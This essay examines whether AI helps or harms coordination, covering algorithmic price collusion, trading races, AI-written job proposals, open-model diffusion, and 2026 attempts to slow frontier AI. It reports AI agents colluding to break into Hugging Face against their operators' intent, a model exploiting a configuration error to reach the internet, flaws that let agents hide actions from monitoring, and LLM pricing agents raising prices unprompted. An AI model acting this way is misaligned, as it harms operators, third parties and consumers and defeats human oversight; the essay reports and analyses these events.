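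The most ambitious tools would check whether people keep their word. An oversight body's AI could compare a government department's public claims with its internal records and report any contradictions without releasing the records. Rival organisations could hire an AI auditor to inspect one side's confidential data, answer questions that both had agreed on, and then delete the data. Two AI developers would need such an auditor to verify a pause. Forethought considers it one of the hardest tools to build because it would have to be extremely reliable, even against a party trying to deceive it.

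Forethought expects businesses to adopt AI tools for negotiation and arbitration because they save money. It expects diplomats and groups as large as whole societies to adopt them more slowly. The most important collective action problems may therefore be among the last that these tools help solve.

It also warns that the same tools could help AI companies collude against the public or help a small group plan a coup. Confidential negotiation and monitoring would be particularly useful to conspirators, who have always had trouble trusting each other and hiding their plans. People might also behave worse in general if automated agreements replaced the social ties that now reward decency.

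On balance, Forethought favours developing some versions of the tools, because it thinks that somebody will build them anyway and that they could help the rest of society organise against abuse. The second reason depends on large groups benefiting as much as small ones. If four companies want to fix prices, only those four have to agree, and each stands to gain a lot. Their million customers each lose only a little and would rather leave the resistance to someone else. Easy, secret coordination could therefore help the companies sooner than it helps their customers. Forethought sees less danger in tools that work in the open, such as transparent group mediation, and considers these the closest to being ready.

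## Evidence from automated agents already at work

Some evidence from outside the laboratory already supports Forethought's concern that secret coordination could help sellers sooner than customers. In 2017, software that uses AI to set prices became widely available to German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that in local markets with two or three stations, margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) rose only if every station adopted the software. Nobody has produced direct evidence that the stations negotiated or agreed on anything.

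### Petrol stations that match every cut

No public list shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers had to infer adoption from prices (Clark and Ershov 2023). Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. A single change could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four behaviors fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were advertising the software.

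Stations that buy software may also differ from the rest in other ways. The study allowed for this by using differences between brands, because a brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for a station regardless of how good its manager is. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Stations without a local rival saw no clear gain. Better demand prediction should have helped those stations too, so this suggests that the software weakened competition. In markets of two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had.

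A 2021 draft of the study, which used slightly different tests for adoption, gives more detail on pairs of stations. Margins didn't change when only one of the two adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre when both did. That rise came only after about a year, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. The stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to follow a rival's increase.

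Matching price cuts quickly is enough to keep prices high. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent and draws 500 litres an hour from the other, which raises its earnings to €135 an hour. Once the rival matches the cut, each earns €90 an hour. If the rival takes four hours to react, the first station gains €140, which it then loses at €10 an hour over the next 14 hours. If the rival reacts in five minutes, the gain is less than €3 and disappears within 20 minutes. A pricing program that has learned this pattern will not cut its price.

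This counts as coordination for the stations, since they all earn more than they would by competing, but drivers pay higher prices. It also fits the strongest version of the first claim, because nobody built an institution to produce it. However, an existing government system for reporting prices in real time did help. It was introduced so that drivers could find the cheapest petrol nearby, but it also let each station's software check what its rivals were charging.

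The researchers could not see which product a station used, so they can't tell whether rival programs learned to avoid price wars or whether one vendor's program was setting prices for competing stations. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) also shows that automated pricing can raise prices without the usual strategies for collusion. In its model, prices can rise even if only one firm has the faster technology. That doesn't fit the German pairs, where a single adopter made no difference, but the paper's result for markets in which every firm automates might fit them.

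### Language models as sellers

According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiments on whether language models raise prices without instructions to collude. The models raised prices under various wordings of their instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues then tested whether models still do this when the sellers differ from each other. Their agents, mostly based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, saw their own sales and profits but not the formula that linked sales to prices. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

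| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| two short-sighted | about 0% |
| two patient | 22% |
| one patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| two patient, one a smaller model | 21% |
| three patient | 36% |
| four patient | 11% |
| five patient | 3% |

These results mostly follow the theory of repeated games. A seller that ignores the future can't credibly threaten to punish a rival later, and one that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to punish. Coordination also broke down as the number of sellers grew, although three managed higher prices than two. Surprisingly, a difference in capability did little to hinder coordination. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed, though they took longer to settle. Differences in capability may therefore be less of an obstacle to coordination than unequal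 information.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harder market, in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. In theory, this drives prices down almost to cost, and most of the simpler learning programs they tested eventually reached that level. Language models kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set a new price every round after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices. When the models saw only a summary and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds, prices fell towards the competitive level.

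In some mixed markets, one model posted a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, so both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators who inspect only a company's model and its instructions will miss much of what determines its prices. Sellers would have reason to adopt such agents even if nobody planned to collude, because the agents earned more than simpler programs that learn slowly. That advantage mostly disappeared against programs that made full use of rivals' prices.

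These experiments were all simulations, so for now the German stations provide better evidence about real customers. But the experiments suggest that language models could reach a similar result without a year of practice.

### Pricing software in court

Competition law might stop some of this, but American courts have so far focused on what data the sellers share. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), hotel guests allege that casino hotels in Atlantic City sent confidential prices and occupancy figures to the same software company. Its program recommended room rates, which the hotels allegedly charged 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in July 2026. The Third Circuit observed that gaps in communication and the cost of ensuring compliance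 used to hinder collusion, and that algorithms can now bridge such gaps. Krier hopes AI will reduce these same transaction costs.

The ruling lets the case continue but does not find anyone liable. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this is the first time a federal appeals court has let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a case about Las Vegas hotels that licensed software from the same vendor. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* points out that the guests in that case had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other.

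Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees a consensus emerging that such claims can proceed if the software pools rivals' confidential data, and will otherwise fail. A Justice Department official has applied similar reasoning to language models. That test would do little about software like the German stations', which could learn from public prices. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries companies can legally adopt such software independently, even if prices rise as a result. They suggest that authorities could test programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high.

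### Races that last millionths of a second

In stock trading, by contrast, automated rivals might all gain by holding back, but none does. If a trading firm offers shares at £10.00 and a price change elsewhere makes them worth £10.01, the first rival to reach the exchange can buy at the old price unless the firm withdraws its offer first. A firm that installs a faster connection wins more of these races, so the others have to follow. Once they all have one, they arrive in the same order as before, and each has paid for the upgrade. The outcome is the same in a Tullock contest when every party's capability grows equally.

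Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data show only the winner's trade, but they also had the losing firms' messages, which arrived too late. Their sample covered 43 trading days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Shares in the average large company had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume.

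A typical race is worth only half a tick, which is the smallest amount by which a price can change. But together the races amount to a charge of about 0.005% on all trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Firms that offer shares for sale expect to lose some races, so they protect themselves by setting slightly worse prices for everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that firms compete for about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. The firms may spend more or less than this on speed.

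The best-known remedy is the frequent batch auction, which the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. A firm 10 millionths of a second ahead would benefit only if the interval ended within that time, or about once in 10,000 races. Otherwise, its rivals' orders would arrive in time too, and they would all have to compete by offering better prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate the races would reduce investors' cost of trading promptly by 17%.

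Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions. One likely reason is that exchanges make money from speed by charging trading firms for fast data and for space near the exchange's computers. An exchange that changed its rules alone would also have to attract traders away from markets where everyone else already trades. So the exchanges have their own collective action problem, separate from the one between trading firms.

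It is less obvious why the trading firms don't restrain themselves. Six of them account for more than 80% of all wins and losses, and they meet every minute, which should make restraint easier to sustain. Unlike the petrol stations, they may be unable to check whether their rivals are holding back. A station's price is public at once, whereas a trading firm can build a faster connection in secret and profit from it before its rivals know why they are losing. Even if the six agreed to stop, a seventh firm could enter and win the races. More intelligent software would not remove either problem.

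### Job applications that anyone can write

In the third case, AI made communication easier but left people with less useful information. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 small programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers from around the world apply with a short written proposal and a price. It compared jobs posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those posted afterwards. A language model scored how closely each proposal fitted the job, and the website's records showed how long most of the workers had spent on their proposals.

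Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored proposal was a useful signal of a worker's ability. Suppose a proposal raises a worker's expected earnings by $5. A good programmer quickly understands what the job requires and can write one in $3 worth of time, but a poor programmer would need $8 worth. Only the good programmer writes one, so the employer can tell them apart. If AI writes proposals for free, both workers send one and the employer can't tell them apart. The good programmer can't restore the signal by writing her own, because the employer can't see whether she used AI.

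The data fit this account. Before ChatGPT was released, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Better-tailored proposals also predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully. After the release, employers placed much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted successful completion. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the chance that any one application would succeed fell by more than half.

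To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and then removed written proposals from the model. Employers in the model hired the best fifth of workers 19% less often and the worst fifth 14% more often. Workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spent time writing proposals. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages made up for hiring worse programmers, and the total loss was only 1%.

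These percentages come from a simulation that assumes proposals have become completely useless. On the real website, employers filled nearly as large a share of jobs as before, and workers completed nearly as many of them. The harm therefore seems modest so far, and it falls mainly on good workers who can no longer prove their ability. It still counts against the argument that AI will bring people together by lowering transaction costs, and it supports the warning by Shahidi and colleagues about effortless cover letters. Each worker had good reason to use AI whatever the others did, so no worker could have prevented the harm alone.

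### Agents that helped each other

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents at OpenAI worked together for several days in July 2026, against their operators' intent, to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, estimates that about 1,200 agents were in unauthorised contact.

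The blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that this shows any special talent for cooperation. He quotes one agent's reasoning that helping another had no direct benefit, but that the group might later produce something useful for its own task. He argues that agents that help each other for such reasons can fall into the same competitive traps as people. He thinks only a single very powerful agent, or copies of one model that regard themselves as the same individual, would avoid these traps, and he expects neither.

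We can't tell from one quotation why so many agents cooperated, but his caution seems right. The agents belonged to one company and could use each other's results, so they had far less reason for conflict than agents of rival companies would. Even under such conditions, agents don't always cooperate. In the experiments by Yadav and colleagues, copies of OpenAI's o3 often withheld information they could have shared at no loss to themselves.

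### Who had a way to coordinate

The petrol stations coordinated at drivers' expense, and OpenAI's agents coordinated at the expense of their operators and Hugging Face. The trading firms kept racing, and the job applicants lost a signal that had helped the best of them. Coordination didn't consistently increase with the software's sophistication. The stations' programs were much simpler than a modern language model, but the stations had few rivals, competed with them constantly and could see every price. Those conditions probably matter more than intelligence when a group is small. More capable agents might still coordinate in harder conditions, for example by keeping prices high among five sellers, which Keppo and colleagues' agents could not do.

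These systems are weaker evidence about whether AI could produce agreements that include everyone affected. The pricing software could change prices but not offer contracts, and the drivers had no delegates to receive an offer. Krier's proposal is meant for losses like theirs. An extra 3.2 cents a litre adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, which is too little to justify organising a protest but could be worth a few seconds of a delegate's time.

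Delegates that just sent each driver to the cheapest station would not be enough. If a one-cent cut attracted all the rival's customers instead of half, the station that made it would earn €180 an hour, but only for the five minutes before the rival matched it. Suppose instead that the delegates of 1,000 drivers pool their purchases for a month, 100,000 litres in all, and ask both stations for sealed offers. If both offer a margin of 10 cents and split the order, each earns €5,000. If one offers 8 cents instead, it wins the whole order and earns €8,000, and its rival cannot respond until the following month. Patient stations might still learn to take turns winning, but undercutting would be much more tempting than it is now.

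## Data on how fast AI capabilities spread, and to whom

A buying group of 1,000 drivers would need delegates good enough to deal with the petrol stations' software. Many who expect competition to continue doubt that ordinary people will have them in time, because they think AI will spread gradually and in proportion to existing wealth and power. But a user needs access to a capable model, money to run it, the skills and equipment to do something useful with it, and permission to use its strongest functions, and these spread at different speeds.

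### Access to capable models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers (weights) that determine how it behaves. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones shows how long the company that first had a capability can control who uses it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this delay averaged four months between January and May 2026. Its researchers combine the results of many tests into one score per model. For each day, they took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better, meaning that the open model scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the test results. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the delay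 grew to six months.

Four months is probably an underestimate. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so there is no sign that the delay is shrinking.

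Cyber capabilities are worth tracking separately because attackers can use them against everyone else. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate is based on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, but the two organisations used different tests, so the lag may not have grown since July.

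A lag measured in months can be misleading when the leading models suddenly improve. AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These two closed models from April 2026 brought some of the largest gains in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at developing attacks that exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser.

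### Last year's performance and this year's best

Running a downloaded model still takes computing power. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, although the programming data were too sparse to establish that the price fell on those tests. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

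Suppose a small firm has $100 to spend on a task, just enough to use the best model. If these trends continue, the same performance will cost $10 to $20 a year later, so the firm will be able to do five to ten times as much work of that quality. But using the new best model for the task will cost $300 to $1,800, which only richer rivals can afford, so the firm will fall behind them even though it is better off than before. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models may concentrate among users with large budgets.

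Newer data suggest a slower fall in prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. The results differ partly because Zhu's index covers models of all qualities, whereas Gundlach and colleagues focus on those that offered the best performance for their price. Zhu also finds no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but cites a rival estimate of a thirteenfold fall per year, which cannot be tested with the available data.

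*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of AI models fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, with individual models ranging from one cent to $150. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

Cost doesn't yet seem to limit ordinary business use of AI more at small firms than at large ones. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organisations for the consultancy McKinsey. About one in five said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and the share was similar for large and small organisations. A survey cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) found that roughly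 60% of enterprises were holding back their AI spending, so cost may limit more organisations than McKinsey's figure suggests.

### Who puts AI to work

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, or roughly a tenth of the world's adults, less than three years after its release. Use grew especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. In the United States, the share of adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025, and the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% to 41%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

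Richer countries still use AI more. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that a country with 1% higher income per person used Claude about 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country with twice the income per person would use it about 62% more, so use rises less than proportionally with income. These data cover only one company's product and don't measure what people gained from using it.

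Firms have moved more slowly. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May 2026. The figure was 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% for those with four or fewer. Use had grown since December among firms with at least 20 employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. These figures aren't comparable with those from before November 2025 because the Bureau broadened its question that month from AI use in producing goods or services to use in any business function.

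A firm with 250 employees is only about twice as likely to use AI as a firm with four. This comparison doesn't account for how much each firm uses AI, because the survey counts a shop that drafts one email with AI the same as a bank that automates a department. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a more detailed version of the survey, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI at all.

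The gap looks wider for more demanding uses. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with over $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at about 22% among smaller ones. Both groups can buy the same models and report similar trouble with costs, so the difference probably comes from what each group already has, such as software staff, well-organised data and managers with time to change how people work.

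McKinsey's survey offers some support for this explanation. McKinsey classed 6% of respondents as "high performers" because they reported significant value from AI and credited it with at least 5% of operating profit. Nearly three quarters of them said they had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with one quarter of the others. But they were also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI, and they may be better run in general, so the survey can't isolate the effect of redesigning work.

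### Permission to use the strongest functions

Developers limit some capabilities to users they approve. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

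Money alone isn't enough to get this kind of access. A hospital with a large budget may have to wait while a software company on the approved list uses the stronger model. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, one developer suspended a new frontier model days after its launch under a US government directive, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry*. Developers and officials will usually choose organisations they already know and consider important, so permission tends to follow existing power more closely than access or price does.

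The restrictions are well justified, but they can't last much longer than closed models' lead over open ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but testers got around this by repeating the request a few times. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

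Defenders may not be able to use the delay well. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model, to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack. Equal access can favour whichever side needs less time to act, since an attacker could start as soon as a fix appears, but the fix protects users only once they install it. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web makes a similar point, that ransomware gangs can change tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do.

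### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between the invention of better AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. They argue that rapid progress in methods doesn't remove the limits on product development or adoption.

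Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Early adopters replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor around the flow of work and retrained their staff, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and organisations have to test each use carefully.

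The McKinsey survey fits this account fairly well. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

Competition could also explain the flat profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 10% and competition forces them all to lower their prices to match, customers gain, but profits are the same as if AI had achieved nothing. McKinsey's profit figures are therefore consistent with both slow diffusion and fast diffusion under strong competition, although the large number of firms still experimenting suggests that slow diffusion is much of the reason profits are flat.

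The stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor comes from activities that need little reorganisation. Hundreds of millions of people began using ChatGPT without waiting for their workplaces to be redesigned. An attacker can use an open model without the approvals a hospital would need, and a software company can change how it works sooner than a railway can. Their account seems right for much of the economy but much weaker for hacking, persuasion and AI research, which matter a great deal in a race between developers.

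They also doubt that competition has to make AI unsafe. They think such races differ by industry and that regulators can handle them as they have in the past. They cite self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records suffered for it. This happened because crashes are visible and the company responsible pays for much of the damage. The example is weaker evidence about harms that fall mainly on outsiders. Slow diffusion would still help with those harms by giving legislators years to write rules before the technology was everywhere. It would also delay Krier's proposal, which needs capable delegates in ordinary households and firms.

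### Fixed tasks and contests

The premise that AI capabilities spread gradually and proportionally is only partly right. A given level of capability usually reaches open models within four to seven months, and Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best available performance within a year. On that timescale, access is becoming more equal. Until open models catch up, the newest capabilities are concentrated among those who can pay for them and have permission to use them. Larger organisations use AI more, though less than in proportion to their size, and over the past year use has shifted towards them. That shift could reverse as products become easier to use, but one year of survey data is too little to show whether it will.

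Which of these trends matters depends on the task. Comparing petrol prices or drafting a simple contract requires a certain level of skill, and an agent that has it stays useful when someone else buys a better one. Falling prices for a fixed level of performance will let nearly everyone use agents for such tasks, which supports the first claim. In haggling, litigation and hacking, the result also depends on the other side's skill. A small firm whose agent improves tenfold can still lose to a rival with the newest model. In Anthropic's office market, the people with weaker agents got worse terms.

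Even for the easier tasks, agreements that need everyone's participation will have to wait for the slowest adopters. If each of ten owners has a one-in-five chance of using AI, the rate among the smallest American firms, and they adopt it independently, the chance that all ten use it is about one in ten million. Neighbours in the same trade would probably adopt it together, which makes the odds much better. But some will likely hold out for years, and people will have to negotiate with them without AI.

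If AI capabilities grew by exactly the same proportion for every party, their positions in a Tullock contest would not change, as the second claim predicts. If capabilities became concentrated in fewer parties, those parties could reach an agreement more easily, but everyone else would be excluded. If capabilities became more equal, weaker parties would gain bargaining power, but a deal would need the consent of more rivals.

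That last effect is already a problem for the two developers considering a six-month pause. Open models lag by four to seven months, so if their makers continue during the pause, they could catch up, or nearly catch up, before it ends. The followers might slow down too, since some may rely on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), but nobody has measured how much they depend on it. Unless the followers depend on it heavily, the two leaders would have to include companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot in the pact or accept losing most of their lead.

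## Attempts in 2026 to slow AI development together

In 2026, the companies with the best AI systems faced a collective action problem much like that of the two developers considering a six-month pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none felt able to slow down alone. If capable AI makes agreements easier to reach, these companies should have been among the first to benefit.

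| Date | Step | Who was bound | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Anthropic alone, less tightly than before | outside reviewers of its risk reports |
| 28 July | employees' letter | nobody | nothing to check |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | each company alone, for as long as it chose | mainly the company itself |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators | each company, by its own promise | the public, if the evaluators publish |
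| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its best models | OpenAI alone | mainly OpenAI |
| 25 September | US–China hotline and dialogue | neither government, beyond talking | nothing to check |
| 29 September | White House accord | six companies, voluntarily | auditors working with each company |
| 22 November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits | nobody, unless rivals agree | rivals, from published scores |
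| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model | Anthropic alone | possibly its outside evaluators |

### A dropped promise and a letter

Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause if its models were about to reach a more dangerous level before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company mainly justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and its rivals didn't. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

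The old promise was never a credible commitment, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar promises. Under the new condition, Anthropic would pause only when pausing would disadvantage it least.

In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building new AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request but noted that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

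The programmer Simon Willison lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who signed. Few people had more power to slow AI development themselves. They may have believed that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, or been unwilling to accept what they would lose by it. The letter is consistent with both explanations.

The US government had already shown that it could stop a release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These restrictions were the year's clearest examples of binding restraint because companies could not decline them. But they applied to finished models and did not stop companies from training new ones.

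### Pauses after security failures

The first pauses came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed less severe incidents of its own, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

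In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also abandoned the release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra that had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

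Outsiders could confirm little of this. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research described flaws they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

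None of these pauses required an agreement. An AI company whose agents escape faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps new regulation, so it has its own reasons to stop. The pauses show that developers will give up days or weeks of progress when they would bear much of the harm themselves, but they are much weaker evidence that developers would do the same when the harm would fall mostly on other people.

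### Amodei's plan and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one in July but more capable could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

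In the first of his three steps, Anthropic would act on its own, giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees so that they could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. He was presumably referring to competition law. If three companies agreed to withhold their better models for six months, a court might treat them as a cartel. A government could remove this obstacle, but more intelligent negotiators would not.

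Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited a delay Meta had chosen itself.

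So Altman matched the step that involved no slowdown, and neither he nor Musk committed to limiting the pace of development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds a reason to suspect Amodei's motives: his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. Amodei could be entirely sincere, but his rivals can't tell, because self-interest would lead him to make the same proposal.

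### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

The Chinese complaint had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also supported restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the copying of American models through distillation. In Fearon's model, a side that is growing stronger can reassure its rival by giving up some of its strength. Amodei proposed that the United States keep its strength, because he doesn't want authoritarian governments to build the most powerful AI first. China would need another reason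 to agree to a slowdown, such as protection from accidents that would harm both countries.

The United States and China agreed to talk. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. The channel can help prevent misunderstandings. For example, if an American AI agent escapes and attacks a Chinese company, the United States can explain that it was an accident. But the channel can't show that either country has stopped training a model, and neither country promised to stop.

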